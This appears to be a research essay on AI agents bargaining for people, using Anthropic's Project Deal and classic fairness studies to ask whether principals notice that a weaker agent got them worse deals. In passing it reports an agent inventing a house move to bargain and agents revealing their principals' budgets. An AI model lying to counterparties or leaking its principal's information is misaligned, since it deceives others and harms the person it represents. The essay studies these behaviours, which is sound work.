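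A generally capable agent can still bargain badly. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* that companies train assistants to be open and agreeable, which makes them poor representatives. The researchers observed leading models volunteering their principals' private information and backing down at the first resistance. Zhu and colleagues found that the same openness cost some buyers money, because their agents revealed the budget when the seller asked and then agreed to pay more than the retail price.

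Hua and colleagues tested whether training could fix this by having a small model practise negotiation and scheduling. Before training, only 3% of its opening offers as a buyer were below its target price, so it rarely had room to raise its offer without exceeding the target. After training, 78% were below it. A version trained on all six of their tasks scored 0.627 on average, slightly above the much larger GPT-5.2 at 0.613. Paying for a larger general-purpose model therefore does not necessarily buy a better negotiator.

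An agent can do worse because of its instructions, even when the model stays the same. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra asked people to write instructions for an agent negotiating over a used Toyota Camry, both as the buyer and as the seller. The seller could otherwise trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so there was $4,000 to divide. Participants could test their instructions as often as they liked before submitting them, and their bonus depended on how much of this surplus their agents won.

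This design answers the objection about welfare. Anyone who accepted a worse result because they liked the car, disliked haggling or wanted to be kind to a colleague would have lost part of their bonus. Everyone had the same goal, so differences in the results came from how they instructed their agents and from the model's randomness.

*Agentic Interactions* found that results varied at least as much when agents negotiated the sale as when people negotiated it themselves. Numerical representations of the prompts' wording explained about 63% of the variation. The prompt writers' personal characteristics, such as gender and personality, explained about 17%, even though the agents had no information about them. The paper calls the skill of getting an agent to pursue one's goals "machine fluency".

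Imas and colleagues found that better models made little difference, whereas in Project Deal the model mattered and aggressive instructions had no clear effect. Differences in how participants instructed their agents may help reconcile these findings. Imas's participants wrote a whole bargaining strategy and practised with it, while those in Project Deal gave only a short interview. Asking an agent to be tough is also much vaguer than telling it when to concede and by how much.

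The budget in an agent's instructions can change the price it gets. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, average discounts varied by almost nine percentage points across budgets, and buyers with more to spend got smaller discounts. Part of that is automatic, because a buyer with a low budget can only accept low prices. But the agents with large budgets were also told to get the lowest possible price, and they often stopped negotiating early.

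Liang and Xu found a still stronger effect from telling both agents what share of a deal's value each side would keep with every extra round. At a setting of 0.9, a profit of $100 now would be worth $90 one round later, and at 0.4 only $40. Differences in these settings accounted for 90% of the variation the experiment could explain in how the agents split the surplus. A seller who tells her agent that she is in a hurry may get a lower price, particularly if the agent tells the buyer.

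A principal can rewrite poor instructions or switch to a stronger model, but neither helps much if the agent is capable and is not working for her. A researcher could test whether a selling agent is holding back by giving it matched sales that differ only in who benefits from a low price.

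## What people judge when they call a deal fair

If Ruth learned that another agent would have sold her camera for $95 instead of $80, she would know that her own agent had cost her $15, but she could still wonder whether $80 was a fair price. People judge fairness by several standards that depend on different facts, and survey respondents who are asked only how fair a deal was can choose which standard to use.

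### Splitting the gain evenly

When two people have to divide a sum of money and neither has a better claim to it, many people think each should get half. Economists study this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other accepts or refuses it. If the second player refuses, both get nothing, so someone who cared only about money would accept any positive offer.

People will often give up money to avoid accepting or rewarding unfair treatment. *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1986) describes experiments in which many people asked to divide $10 with someone else offered half, and most recipients would give up $2 rather than accept an unfair share. In another experiment, about three quarters of participants gave up $1 by choosing to split $10 evenly with a stranger who had treated someone else fairly, rather than $12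 with one who had not.

Players in these games can see the whole sum, but Ruth doesn't know the buyer's limit, so she can't tell that an even split would have meant $90. Huang et al., in *Fairness has less impact when agents are less informed*, found that the effect of fairness concerns on a transaction depends on what the negotiators (the "agents" in the title) know. A principal who sees only a price will struggle to object to a lopsided split.

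### Charging the usual price

Most buyers and sellers know roughly what something normally costs. In 1984 and 1985, Kahneman and his co-authors telephoned residents of Toronto and Vancouver and asked them to judge whether shops, landlords and employers in short stories had acted fairly. To compare versions of a story, the researchers read each one to different people.

| What happens in the story | Respondents who called it unfair |
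|---|---|
| A hardware store raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a snowstorm | 82% |
| A grocer pays 30 cents more for each lettuce and charges customers 30 cents more | 21% |
| A landlord learns that a tenant has taken a job nearby and adds $40 a month to the planned rent | 91% |
| A photocopying shop cuts an employee's wage from $9 to $7 an hour because other shops now pay $7 | 83% |
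| The employee leaves, and the shop pays a replacement $7 | 27% |
| A store auctions its last Cabbage Patch doll a week before Christmas | 74% |
| The store gives the proceeds of the auction to UNICEF | 21% |

Splitting the gain from a sale evenly would often allow the price rises that people condemned. Suppose the hardware store pays $10 for a shovel and a customer would normally pay up to $20, so a price of $15 divides the gain equally. If she would pay up to $40 after the storm, the equal-gain price rises to $25. When the store charges $20, she gains twice as much as the store does, yet most respondents thought it should have kept the old price.

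Kahneman and colleagues explain people's answers with a **reference transaction**, a relevant precedent such as the last price a customer paid or the going market rate. In their account, customers are entitled to the reference price and firms to their usual profit. A grocer may therefore raise prices to cover higher costs, but a store may not charge more for shovels just because customers badly need them.

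In the photocopying shop example, the fairness of a wage depends on the precedent: $7 an hour is unfair to an employee used to $9 but acceptable for a newcomer. According to "Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking", a reference works "because it is normal, not necessarily because it is just", and terms people first resent can become the new reference. Someone who has only ever used a weak agent might therefore come to see the prices it gets as normal.

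People can sometimes choose which reference price to judge a deal by. When a car dealer facing a shortage added $200 to the list price, 71% of respondents objected, but only 42% objected when a dealer withdrew a $200 discount and charged the list price. In the second case, customers could treat either the discounted price or the list price as normal. A seller of used goods has even more reference prices to choose from, such as what she paid, what she asked, or what similar items sell for online.

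The size of a price increase may also matter less than one would expect. About three quarters of respondents thought it unfair for a grocery chain to charge 5% more in a town where it had no competition, and their answers did not differ significantly when the increase was 10% or 15%. If principals judge in a similar way, their view of whether a deal is fair may not change when an agent sells an item for $2 or $3 less, unless the price drops below what they consider normal.

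These surveys concerned firms and their customers, employees and tenants, not colleagues selling each other used bikes. Kahneman and colleagues note that people accept sellers taking the highest price they can get for things with an active resale market, such as houses and paintings. Respondents might well have been more lenient towards Ruth than towards the hardware store.

### Bargaining by proper means

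A price can also be unfair because of how the parties reached it. *Self-Serving Biases* (Charness and Haruvy, 1999) distinguishes the fairness of an outcome (distributive justice) from the fairness of the process behind it (procedural justice). It cites a study of child-custody disputes as evidence that process can matter at least as much as outcome to people's satisfaction.

Ruth's buyer said that the camera's light meter might need repair, which was honest bargaining if he had noticed a fault. If he made it up, he got the $80 price by lying, and Ruth could reasonably call the sale unfair even if $80 is the going rate. Her own agent might have lied too, as one in Project Deal did when it invented a recent house move. A principal who sees only the result can't judge whether either side lied, so a high fairness rating may partly reflect an assumption that the agents were honest.

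Good bargaining can be hard to tell from improper bargaining. Finding out how much a buyer can afford is a useful skill in a seller's agent, and some of the buyer agents that Zhu and colleagues tested revealed their budgets when asked. But an agent that raises its price after learning that a buyer has no alternative does much the same as the landlord whom 91% of respondents condemned.

### Giving people equally good agents

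The remaining standard compares principals with one another. Celine might accept that $38 was a fair price between her and Rowan, and still think it unfair that Haiku sold her bike while Opus sold her colleagues' belongings. She would be complaining about whoever assigned the agents, even if Rowan did nothing wrong.

A loss alone does not mean the service was unequal. If everyone in the market had used Haiku, Celine could still have received $27 less than in an Opus sale, but nobody would have had a better agent than she did. Her loss is unfair in this sense only if participants were owed agents of similar quality.

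The bike shows how the four standards can give different answers about one price:

| Standard | Facts that decide it | The bike at $38 |
|---|---|---|
| Even split | The least Celine would accept and the most Rowan would pay | Fair if these were $11 and $65 |
| Usual price | What similar bikes sell for | Fair if they sell for about $40 |
| Proper procedure | What the agents said and did | Fair if neither misled the other |
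| Equal service | How good the other participants' agents were | Unfair if the others had better agents |

The limits of $11 and $65 are hypothetical, as were the $30 and $100 used earlier. At a price of $38, Celine gets only 11% of the surplus under the earlier limits but half under the new ones, because $38 is halfway between them.

A sale that is better for Celine can seem less fair. At $65, Opus would have gotten her the most Rowan was willing to pay, leaving him with no gain. Someone who believes in even splits should call the result unfair to Rowan. A principal who rates the $65 sale as less fair than the $38 one may have understood both sales correctly.

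### Better agents and better lawyers

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) defines the term as differences in power, opportunity and outcomes that come from unequal access to agents or from differences in what those agents can do. People may differ in whether they have an agent, how good it is, and how many they can use. In Project Deal everyone had one agent, so only quality varied.

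Their case for treating this as a question of justice draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who was concerned with how a society distributes goods that help people whatever they want from life. Income is one such good, and they suggest that agents may become another. They also argue that agents, unlike earlier technology, act in their owners' place and compete directly with other people's agents, so small advantages could build up across many transactions.

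One objection is that people already buy unequal representation. A litigant with money hires a better lawyer, and few would say she wrongs her opponent by doing so. It is hard to see why using a better bargaining agent should be different, especially when the stakes are low, as in the sale of a used bike.

Sharp and colleagues note that societies tolerate large disparities in access to legal and financial advice. They leave open whether the same norms should apply to agents or whether agents' power and scale call for a stricter standard.

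The objection is weaker than it appears, because tolerating an inequality does not make it fair. Someone who thinks wealthy litigants have an unjust advantage could accept the comparison and object to both unequal lawyers and unequal agents. But anyone who accepts unequal lawyers and rejects unequal agents still needs to explain the difference.

Agents may differ from lawyers in scale. Nobody sends a lawyer to haggle over every purchase, but a company could send a capable agent to thousands of small negotiations at once. Another possible difference is that a client who chooses a cheap lawyer generally knows she is economising, even if she can't judge the lawyer's work very well. Participants in Project Deal did not know which model they had, and someone using Dots may not know which model handled a particular errand. People can hardly have accepted weaker service to save money if they don't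 know they are getting it. This second difference seems the better answer to the objection, and telling people which agent they have would partly address it.

The size of the disadvantage matters too. Sharp and colleagues write that a sophisticated corporate agent can consistently exploit a less capable consumer agent, but in tests by Zhu and colleagues, buyers with a weak agent paid only 1% to 2% more. Most people would not see an extra 1% on a toaster as a serious injustice, though 1% of the price of a house is a lot of money. The argument for calling the disadvantage unfair is stronger for essential services, where Sharp and colleagues worry that premium agents could get their users better outcomes from healthcare and legal systems.

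One remedy proposed for study is "universal basic agency", a guaranteed minimum of AI assistance for every citizen. It would help those who have no agent, but others could still pay for better ones. Even identical agents would not serve everyone equally well, since some people are better at instructing them. Equal agents also need not make people richer. Anthropic estimates that if a buyer and seller both switched from Haiku to Opus, the price would change by only 23 cents.

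### How people favour their own side

Whatever standard people use, they tend to apply it in their own favour, which psychologists call **self-serving bias**. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes a demonstration by Messick and Sentis. Participants imagined that one person had worked seven hours for $25 and another had worked ten hours, and said how much the ten-hour worker should get. Those who imagined being the ten-hour worker said $35.24 on average, and those who imagined being the seven-hour worker said $30.29.

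Equal hourly pay would have given the ten-hour worker $35.71, and equal total pay $25. People who had supposedly worked longer gave answers close to the first amount, while the others' answers averaged about halfway between the two. Because both rules are defensible, people can easily favour the one that suits them without feeling dishonest.

Babcock and colleagues then tested how such bias affects bargaining. They paired 98 business students. One student in each pair played a motorcyclist suing for $100,000 after an accident, and the other played the driver being sued. Both read the same 27 pages about the case and knew the other had read them too. Before negotiating, each student guessed what a real judge had awarded on this evidence, with a reward for accuracy, and said what settlement would be fair.

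The pairs had 30 minutes to settle. Every five minutes without a deal cost each side $5,000 in simulated legal fees, and if they never agreed, the judge's award of $30,560 applied. The results counted towards the students' grades, so they had good reason to take the negotiation seriously.

The researchers asked roughly half of the pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case first. Among the other pairs, the motorcyclists' guesses averaged $21,783 higher than the drivers', and 35% of the pairs failed to settle. Among the pairs who listed weaknesses, the gap was $4,676, too small to distinguish from zero, and 4% failed to settle.

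These figures concern predictions, which a judge's decision can prove wrong. Views about fairness seem harder to shift. In *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, Stark and Milyavsky (2019) gave a similar case to 468 law students acting as lawyers for one side. Listing weaknesses reduced the bias in the students' predictions, but they still favoured their own client when judging what settlement was fair.

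An earlier version of the lawsuit experiment, reported in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), tested whether people become biased while they take in the evidence. Some students learned their role before reading the case, while others read it, gave their judgements, and only learned their role afterwards, just before negotiating (Autor, 2006, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*). Pairs who knew their roles from the beginning settled less often. Hippel and Hoeppner repeated the experiment in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (2019) and got largely similar results.

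### What the bias predicts for a principal

Ruth resembles the students who knew their role from the start, because she wanted a good price before she wrote her instructions. If an impartial person would call $90 fair, she may sincerely think $100 is fair, and the buyer may think $80 is. The bias would therefore lead sellers to find prices a little low and buyers to find them a little high.

A biased standard of fairness does not explain why people would rate a strong agent's deals and a weak agent's deals as equally fair. If Ruth thinks the fair price is $100, a sale at $80 is $20 short and a sale at $95 is $5 short. Her standard is skewed, but the two sales still differ by $15. A biased principal could notice a worse agent as easily as an impartial principal could, provided she saw both results and judged by price.

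The lawsuit experiments may also overstate the bias of someone in Ruth's position. The students gave their views before bargaining, when a favourable reading of the case could help them argue for more money, whereas Ruth's sale is already over. She might even defend a poor price because an agent she chose had agreed to it. The experiments can't show this, since the students did their own bargaining.

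Warning people about the bias would probably not help much. When Babcock and her colleagues told disputants about it, the disputants expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they themselves were immune.

In Charness and Haruvy's own experiment, participants rated work that someone else had done for them, which is closer to judging an agent. Charness and Haruvy randomly assigned 39 students to be employers and 39 to be employees, and assigned each employee a wage. Each employee then chose how much effort to make. More effort cost the employee money and earned the employer more. Before seeing that choice, the employer said how much effort they themselves would have made for the same wage.

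On a scale from 0.1 to 1, employers said they would choose an effort of 0.381 on average, while employees chose 0.329. Self-serving bias may not explain the whole gap, because the employers' effort was hypothetical and cost them nothing. But their satisfaction depended on how the employee's effort compared with their own figure, as well as on how much money they made. They reacted more strongly to a shortfall than to an excess, which had to be about 50% larger to change their satisfaction by the same amount.

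A principal may likewise compare her agent's performance with how she imagines she would have negotiated. Ruth could overrate herself in this comparison, since she never had to persuade the second buyer. The comparison would also be difficult for her because she sees only a price, whereas the employers saw exactly how much effort their employees had made.

### Judging an offer from someone else's AI

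Asking Ruth about her own agent's deal is different from asking a buyer what he thinks of an offer from an AI. The buyer has to decide whether to accept the terms, and he may treat an AI differently from a person. He has no reason to care whether another agent would have served Ruth better.

*Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) reports an experiment in which 78 participants in Osaka took turns with either another person or GPT-5.4 to propose how to divide 100 points. Delay reduced what both sides received. Participants offered an average of 41.7 points to a person and 38.2 to the AI, but they accepted opening offers of less than half at about the same rate from a person (85.3%) and from the AI (86.0%).

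Acceptance rose to 97.6% when the AI's earnings might go towards another participant's payment. The researchers told participants only that their own payment might depend on an AI's earnings, so participants had to infer that the same was true of others. People may have been reluctant to reject an unfair offer when doing so could cost another person money. They could accept an offer for this reason without thinking it fair, so a high acceptance rate is poor evidence of perceived fairness.

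Despite its other benefit, having a person behind the AI hardly changed offers. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, found a similar limit in a much larger experiment. Groups of three divided 12 points, and any two members could make a deal without the third. The screen labelled each of the other players human or AI, though all 2,234 participants were people.

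In groups with both labels, players labelled as AI earned about 18% less per round. They got lower opening offers and were left out of more deals, but most of the gap came from smaller payments in deals that included them. The gap was £0.160 per round when the instructions described the AI as acting independently and £0.148 when they described it as acting for a human. That difference could easily be due to chance, although Godazgar and colleagues could not quite rule out a modest benefit from acting for a human.

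If real markets work the same way, someone who sends an AI to bargain with people may get less than she would in person. A better model might not remove that penalty, because people would still know they were dealing with an AI. The penalty can't explain the gap between Opus and Haiku in Project Deal, where AI agents dealt only with each other.

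## What near-identical average ratings can and cannot show

On average, participants in Project Deal rated the fairness of the deals Opus made for them at 4.05 and those Haiku made at 4.06. Anthropic wrote that people with Haiku "didn't seem to notice" their disadvantage, and in the same article called the inequality "imperceptible to the participants". The second claim is stronger, because people often overlook things they could have noticed.

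The argument from the ratings goes roughly like this:

1. People represented by Haiku got worse deals.
2. If they had noticed, they would have rated those deals as less fair.
3. They rated them as equally fair.
4. Therefore, they did not notice.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. The evidence for worse deals is good, at least on average. It is weaker for any one person, because the typical price advantage was only about $2.50 a deal, and some people will have done better in their Haiku run by luck and so had no loss to notice.

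The weakest step is the assumption that anyone who noticed a loss would have given a lower fairness rating.

### Noticing a loss without calling it unfair

If Celine thinks $38 is about right for a ten-year-old bike with a bad latch, she can call the Haiku sale fair even if she knows the Opus sale would have brought her $27 more.

Most of the losses were also much smaller than Celine's. The average advantage in Project Deal was about an eighth of the average price. A participant who noticed that her $20 lamp had sold for $17.50 might well have left her rating at 4.

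Participants completed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku. The missing deals are the best-established loss from using Haiku, but they could not lower the fairness ratings because participants rated only completed deals. If Haiku failed to sell a participant's lamp, she had no sale to rate as unfair.

The weaker agent can even get a higher average rating, because the deals it fails to close are not rated. Suppose Haiku closes five deals for someone who rates her satisfaction with each at 6. Opus closes the same five, plus two she likes less and rates at 4. Her average is 5.43 for Opus and 6 for Haiku, although Opus got her two additional acceptable deals. Anthropic compared each person's own ratings under the two models, but this does not correct for the problem because the models closed different deals.

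### How two unfair deals can average out as fair

The labels Anthropic gives for the ends of the fairness scale, "unfair to one party" and "unfair to the other", fit two different scales. The parties could be the seller and the buyer, or the person answering and whoever they traded with.

Suppose people rate deals from 1 (unfair to the seller) to 7 (unfair to the buyer), with 4 meaning fair. A woman represented by Haiku pays too much for a book and rates the deal 5, slightly unfair to the buyer. She then sells a lamp for too little and rates that deal 3, slightly unfair to the seller. Her ratings average 4, even though she noticed both losses.

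If 1 means "unfair to me" and 7 means "unfair to the other person", she rates both deals 3, for an average of 3. A participant whose Opus agent bought cheaply and sold at a high price would rate both deals 5. Neither participant's ratings cancel out when averaged, so the two averages are two points apart.

Anthropic's description does not make clear which scale participants used. If they used the seller-and-buyer version, how much their ratings cancelled out would depend on whether people bought about as often as they sold, and they did. In the two mixed runs, Haiku agents made 145 purchases and 156 sales, while Opus agents made 219 purchases and 208 sales.

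### Deals with Opus on one side and Haiku on the other

Anthropic reports one average fairness rating for deals "done by Opus agents" and another for those done by Haiku. But 197 of the 364 deals in the mixed runs had Opus on one side and Haiku on the other. Anthropic probably grouped the fairness ratings by which model represented the person answering, as it did in its satisfaction analysis. If so, each deal between the two models counts in both averages, once through each person's rating.

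This makes cancellation worse on a seller-and-buyer scale. If both principals agree that a deal was slightly unfair to the buyer, both rate it 5. One rating goes into the Opus average and the other into the Haiku average, so the deal moves both averages in the same direction.

A hypothetical case with the real numbers of deals gives an idea of how much could disappear. Assume that everyone rates all their deals and spots every mismatch:

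- When Opus sells to Haiku (93 deals), both principals think the deal slightly unfair to the buyer.
- When Haiku sells to Opus (104 deals), both think it slightly unfair to the seller.
- When a model deals with a copy of itself (115 deals for Opus, 52 for Haiku), both think it fair.

On the seller-and-buyer scale, with ratings sorted by the rater's own agent, the averages are:

- Haiku: (93 × 5 + 104 × 3 + 104 × 4) ÷ 301 = 3.96
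- Opus: (93 × 5 + 104 × 3 + 230 × 4) ÷ 427 = 3.97

There are 104 and 230 ratings of 4 because each deal between two copies has two raters. The averages differ by a hundredth of a point, the same gap as in the real data, even though every participant in this example recognized every unfair deal as unfair.

The result changes completely with the meaning of the scale and the way of sorting:

| | Ends mean seller and buyer | Ends mean "me" and "the other" |
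|---|---|---|
| **Sorted by the rater's agent** | Opus 3.97, Haiku 3.96 | Opus 4.46, Haiku 3.35 |
| **Sorted by the seller's agent** | Opus 4.45, Haiku 3.33 | Opus 4.00, Haiku 4.00 |

Participants probably did not spot every mismatch, and the real ratings may not have come about in this way. But the two averages are evidence that people failed to notice mismatches only if the scale and the sorting rule would have revealed a difference had people noticed. If participants answered in terms of "me" and "the other", and the averages are sorted by the rater's own agent, the real ratings are strong evidence against this kind of widespread awareness, because it would have produced an easily visible gap of more than a point.

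### How large a difference in satisfaction could go unseen

Satisfaction ratings don't have this problem, because a higher number always means a more satisfied participant. They were 0.217 points higher with Opus, and the p-value of 0.378 doesn't show that there was no difference.

The two published figures are enough to work out roughly which true differences remain plausible. The calculation uses the **standard error**, a measure of how far an estimate typically strays from the true value by chance. A p-value of 0.378 corresponds to an estimate 0.88 standard errors away from zero, so:

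- standard error = 0.217 ÷ 0.88 ≈ 0.25
- 95% interval = 0.217 ± (1.96 × 0.247) ≈ −0.27 to +0.70

The data are compatible with anything from people being slightly more satisfied with Haiku to their being more satisfied with Opus by as much as if seven in ten of its deals had been rated one point higher.

If, for illustration, a participant's satisfaction dropped by one point for every $10 she lost, an average loss of $2.50 would lower the average rating by 0.25 points, close to the difference Anthropic estimated. With a standard error of this size, a true difference of 0.25 points would be statistically significant in only about one experiment in six. A null result was therefore by far the most likely outcome even if every participant noticed her losses and minded them in proportion.

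A study's **statistical power** is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size, and researchers commonly aim for 80%. For this study to have 80% power, the true difference would have to be about 0.7 points, or $7 a deal on the same assumption. Few participants can have lost that much on a typical item, since the median price was $12.

The average fairness ratings were closer together than the average satisfaction ratings, but the gap between them was not necessarily measured more precisely. If its standard error was similar to that of the satisfaction gap, the true difference in fairness could be almost half a point in either direction.

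Showing that a difference is negligible requires a different kind of test. Researchers first choose the smallest difference that would matter, then check that the entire plausible range lies below it. If half a point of satisfaction matters, the Project Deal data fail this test because the range extends to 0.70.

### What a 17 to 11 split allows

The ranking of the runs is in some ways the best of the three measures, because it let participants take missing deals into account. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 (61%) ranked their Opus run higher.

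A standard way to find the plausible range for a proportion is the Wilson interval, where *p* is the observed proportion, *n* the number of people, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.607 and *n* = 28, the interval is (0.676 ± 0.193) ÷ 1.137, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 42% to 76%.

With 28 people, at least 20 have to agree before the result is statistically significant, because a split of 19 to 9 has a p-value of 0.09. Even if 70% of all such participants would prefer their Opus run, a group of 28 would reach 20 only about half the time, since the expected number is 19.6.

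These percentages are not the share of people who noticed. Someone who can't tell the runs apart still has to put one of them first, and will choose Opus half the time. If six of the 28 had noticed and preferred Opus, and the other 22 had guessed and split evenly, the result would have been exactly 17 to 11. The table extends this simple model to other shares:

| Participants who notice and prefer Opus | Expected share ranking Opus higher | Chance of a significant result with 28 people |
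|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 4% |
| One in five | 60% | 15% |
| Two in five | 70% | 53% |
| Three in five | 80% | 91% |

The ranking is therefore fairly good evidence that most participants did not both notice the better run and prefer it, but it is very weak evidence about whether a fifth of them did. To have an 80% chance of detecting that, Anthropic would have needed about 195 people who had a different model in each mixed run. Only half of participants would draw one of each, so the study would have needed nearly 400 in total.

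In the model, a perceptive person always ranks Opus higher, which is also too strict. The price advantage averaged about $14 per person, but luck and the mix of goods also affected how well each person did. If the difference between a person's two runs averaged $14 with a standard deviation of $40, the Opus run would have been better for only 64% of people. With a standard deviation of $20, it would have been better for 76%. Both standard deviations are guesses, and the $14 leaves out the value of the extra deals. Still, people who judged their own results perfectly might have split close to 17 to 11.

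### Three readings of the same results

There are three plausible explanations for the near-identical average ratings: participants could not tell that one agent had done worse, they could barely tell, or they noticed and did not care.

The simplest explanation for the equal fairness ratings and the nearly even split in rankings is that people could not tell the outcomes apart. It is more plausible that they struggled to add up small differences across different sets of goods, or did not try, than that they missed differences between individual prices. The survey gave participants the results of all four runs, so Celine, for example, could hardly have missed that a sale at $65 was higher than one at $38.

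The results are at least as consistent with people having a slight ability to tell the difference. Satisfaction and the ranking both leaned towards Opus, as they would if a minority had noticed. But this is weak evidence, because a 17 to 11 split is only 1.9 times as likely if the true preference rate is 61%, the rate that fits it best, as it is if people were guessing. The two measures also aren't independent, since the same people supplied both. If some people did notice, the fairness averages may not have leaned the same way because ratings cancelled out or because people judged fairness by something other than their own loss.

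The third possibility, that people noticed the difference and did not care, gets most of its support from the setting. Participants were selling things they no longer wanted, to colleagues, with $100 that their employer had given them. They might see that one run had brought in $14 less and rank it first anyway because it included a book they liked. This is a reason to think indifference was likely, but none of the ratings directly supports it.

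Which reading is right matters for deals outside the office. If people noticed they were worse off but didn't care, they would presumably start to care once an agent was selling their car, and could switch to a better agent. If they could not tell, raising the stakes would increase their losses without necessarily making them easier to notice. Anthropic's worry that people with weaker agents "might not realize they're worse off" depends on this second reading, which Project Deal gives some support without ruling out the alternatives.

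### Ratings that would separate the readings

Researchers could fix part of this problem without a new experiment. If the ends of the fairness scale referred to the seller and the buyer, a researcher who knows which side each participant was on can recode the answers so that a low number always means "unfair to me". On a 7-point scale where 1 means unfair to the seller, sellers' ratings stay the same and buyers' ratings become 8 minus the original. The woman who gave 5 for the overpriced book she bought and 3 for the underpriced lamp she sold now has two ratings of 3. Her average falls from 4 to 3, which shows that she thought the deals were unfair to her.

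Researchers should also look at how spread out the ratings are. If everyone thought every deal was fair, all the ratings would be 4. If half were 2 and half were 6, the average would still be 4, but nobody would have called their deal fair. The average distance from the middle is 0 in the first case and 2 in the second. Measuring this would show whether people disagreed even though the average was about 4, but it can't replace the recoding because it doesn't show who was on the losing side. It would also help to report how many people called a deal unfair to themselves, because a few large losses can have little effect on an average over hundreds of small sales.

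A more direct approach is to ask people about the money. After seeing a sale, each participant could estimate how much more or less another agent would have got for the same item. Researchers could then compare these guesses with the real differences by fitting a line:

estimated loss = *a* + *b* × actual loss

Here *a* measures general suspicion, the amount people think they lost even when they lost nothing. The slope, *b*, measures detection. If *b* is 0, people's guesses have nothing to do with what happened to them, and if it is 1, an extra dollar lost adds a dollar to the average guess. Together with recoded fairness ratings, the slope would separate the three readings:

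| | Slope of the guesses (*b*) | Recoded fairness ratings |
|---|---|---|
| **Could not tell** | Near 0 | Same for both models |
| **Could tell slightly** | Between 0 and 1 | Perhaps slightly lower with Haiku |
| **Noticed and did not care** | Near 1 | Same for both models |

Measuring the actual loss takes more than one rerun. A single rerun involves a good deal of luck, such as whether a keen buyer still had money left. This noise pulls the slope towards zero, so participants who noticed their losses would look as if they hadn't. In Project Swap, Anthropic re-ran every trading floor dozens of times, and averaging over that many runs gives a much better estimate of what another model would have achieved.

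Researchers could also use the book rankings in Project Swap to measure outcomes without relying on price. They could check whether people notice when their agent gets them their seventh choice and another agent would have got them their second. This test would detect failures like the duplicate snowboard.

Money and rankings can't replace questions about fairness, because people can care about how a deal came about as well as what they got. *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (2026) similarly argues that Kiva, a platform through which people fund small loans, needs two things to judge whether its outcomes are fair: data on which kinds of loans get funded and a way to assess how the people involved perceive those outcomes. It adds that outcomes need comparing with others that were possible. One participant pointed out that treating every loan the same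 may be unfair to borrowers when the loans differ.

The order of the questions would matter too. Asking someone how much money her agent lost her suggests that it lost her some, and she may then give a lower rating to a deal she had been happy with. Researchers should therefore collect the fairness and satisfaction ratings first, then ask everyone about the money, including those with the better agent. If the question only makes people suspicious, it should raise both groups' guesses about their losses by about the same amount.

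## Judging a result with little to compare it with

A traveller in an unfamiliar country learns that a hotel room costs $50 a night. He knows what $50 is worth, but not whether it is a good price for a room there. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) use this example in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* to explain **evaluability**, which is how easily a person can tell whether a given value of an attribute is good or bad. Evaluability depends on what the person knows, so someone who lived in that country could judge the same price at once.

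Ruth is in much the same position when she reads that her camera sold for $80. If a researcher asked her how much more another agent would have got, she would have to guess, because she has barely seen the market.

### Two dictionaries, alone and side by side

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students to imagine they were studying music and planned to spend between $10 and $50 on a second-hand music dictionary. Some saw one dictionary and others saw two, and all said how much they would pay.

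| | 10,000 entries, like new | 20,000 entries, torn cover |
|---|---|---|
| **Average offer from students who saw only this one** | $24 | $20 |
| **Average offer from students who saw both** | $19 | $27 |

Few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can see that a torn cover is a defect. Students who saw only one dictionary therefore judged it mostly by its condition. Those who saw both could tell that the one with the torn cover had twice as many entries, and they offered more for it. The $4 gap between the two groups that each saw one dictionary could be due to chance (p = 0.1), but the reversal in preference when students saw both is very unlikely to be (p < 0.001).

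In another of Hsee's experiments, one sentence of information affected people's judgments much as seeing a second product would. The 202 participants priced CD players. One player held 20 discs, and the other held only five but had less distortion (0.003% rather than 0.01%). Students who saw only one player offered an average of $256 for the 20-disc player and $212 for the five-disc player. Hsee told other students that distortion on the market ranged from 0.002% to 0.012%. Those who saw only one player then offered an average of $177 for the 20-disc player and $222 for the five-disc player.

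### How far a price difference should move a rating

Hsee and colleagues also tested how judgements change with the kind of information people have. They asked 294 students to rate an applicant's potential to succeed at university, from 0 (extremely poor) to 10 (extremely good), based on her score in an unfamiliar exam. Each student saw only one score.

| What the student knew | 1,100 | 1,200 | 1,300 | 1,400 |
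|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Only that higher is better** | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| **The average score was 1,250** | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
| **Scores ran from 1,100 to 1,400** | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

Students who had no information gave almost the same rating whatever the score. Those who knew the average mostly sorted scores into good and bad, so they rated a score of 1,400 only slightly higher than 1,300. Only students who knew the full range clearly distinguished all four scores.

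If prices work in the same way, Ruth's rating of her agent depends on what she knows about the market for cameras. If she knows nothing, she will rate sales at $80 and $95 about equally. If she knows only that she would have accepted $70, both prices will seem good because they are above that. If she knew that such cameras sell for $70 to $110, she would rate the $95 sale clearly higher than the $80 one.

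The exam figures give a rough idea of how small the difference in ratings could be:

change in rating ≈ (price difference ÷ range of possible prices) × change in rating across the whole range

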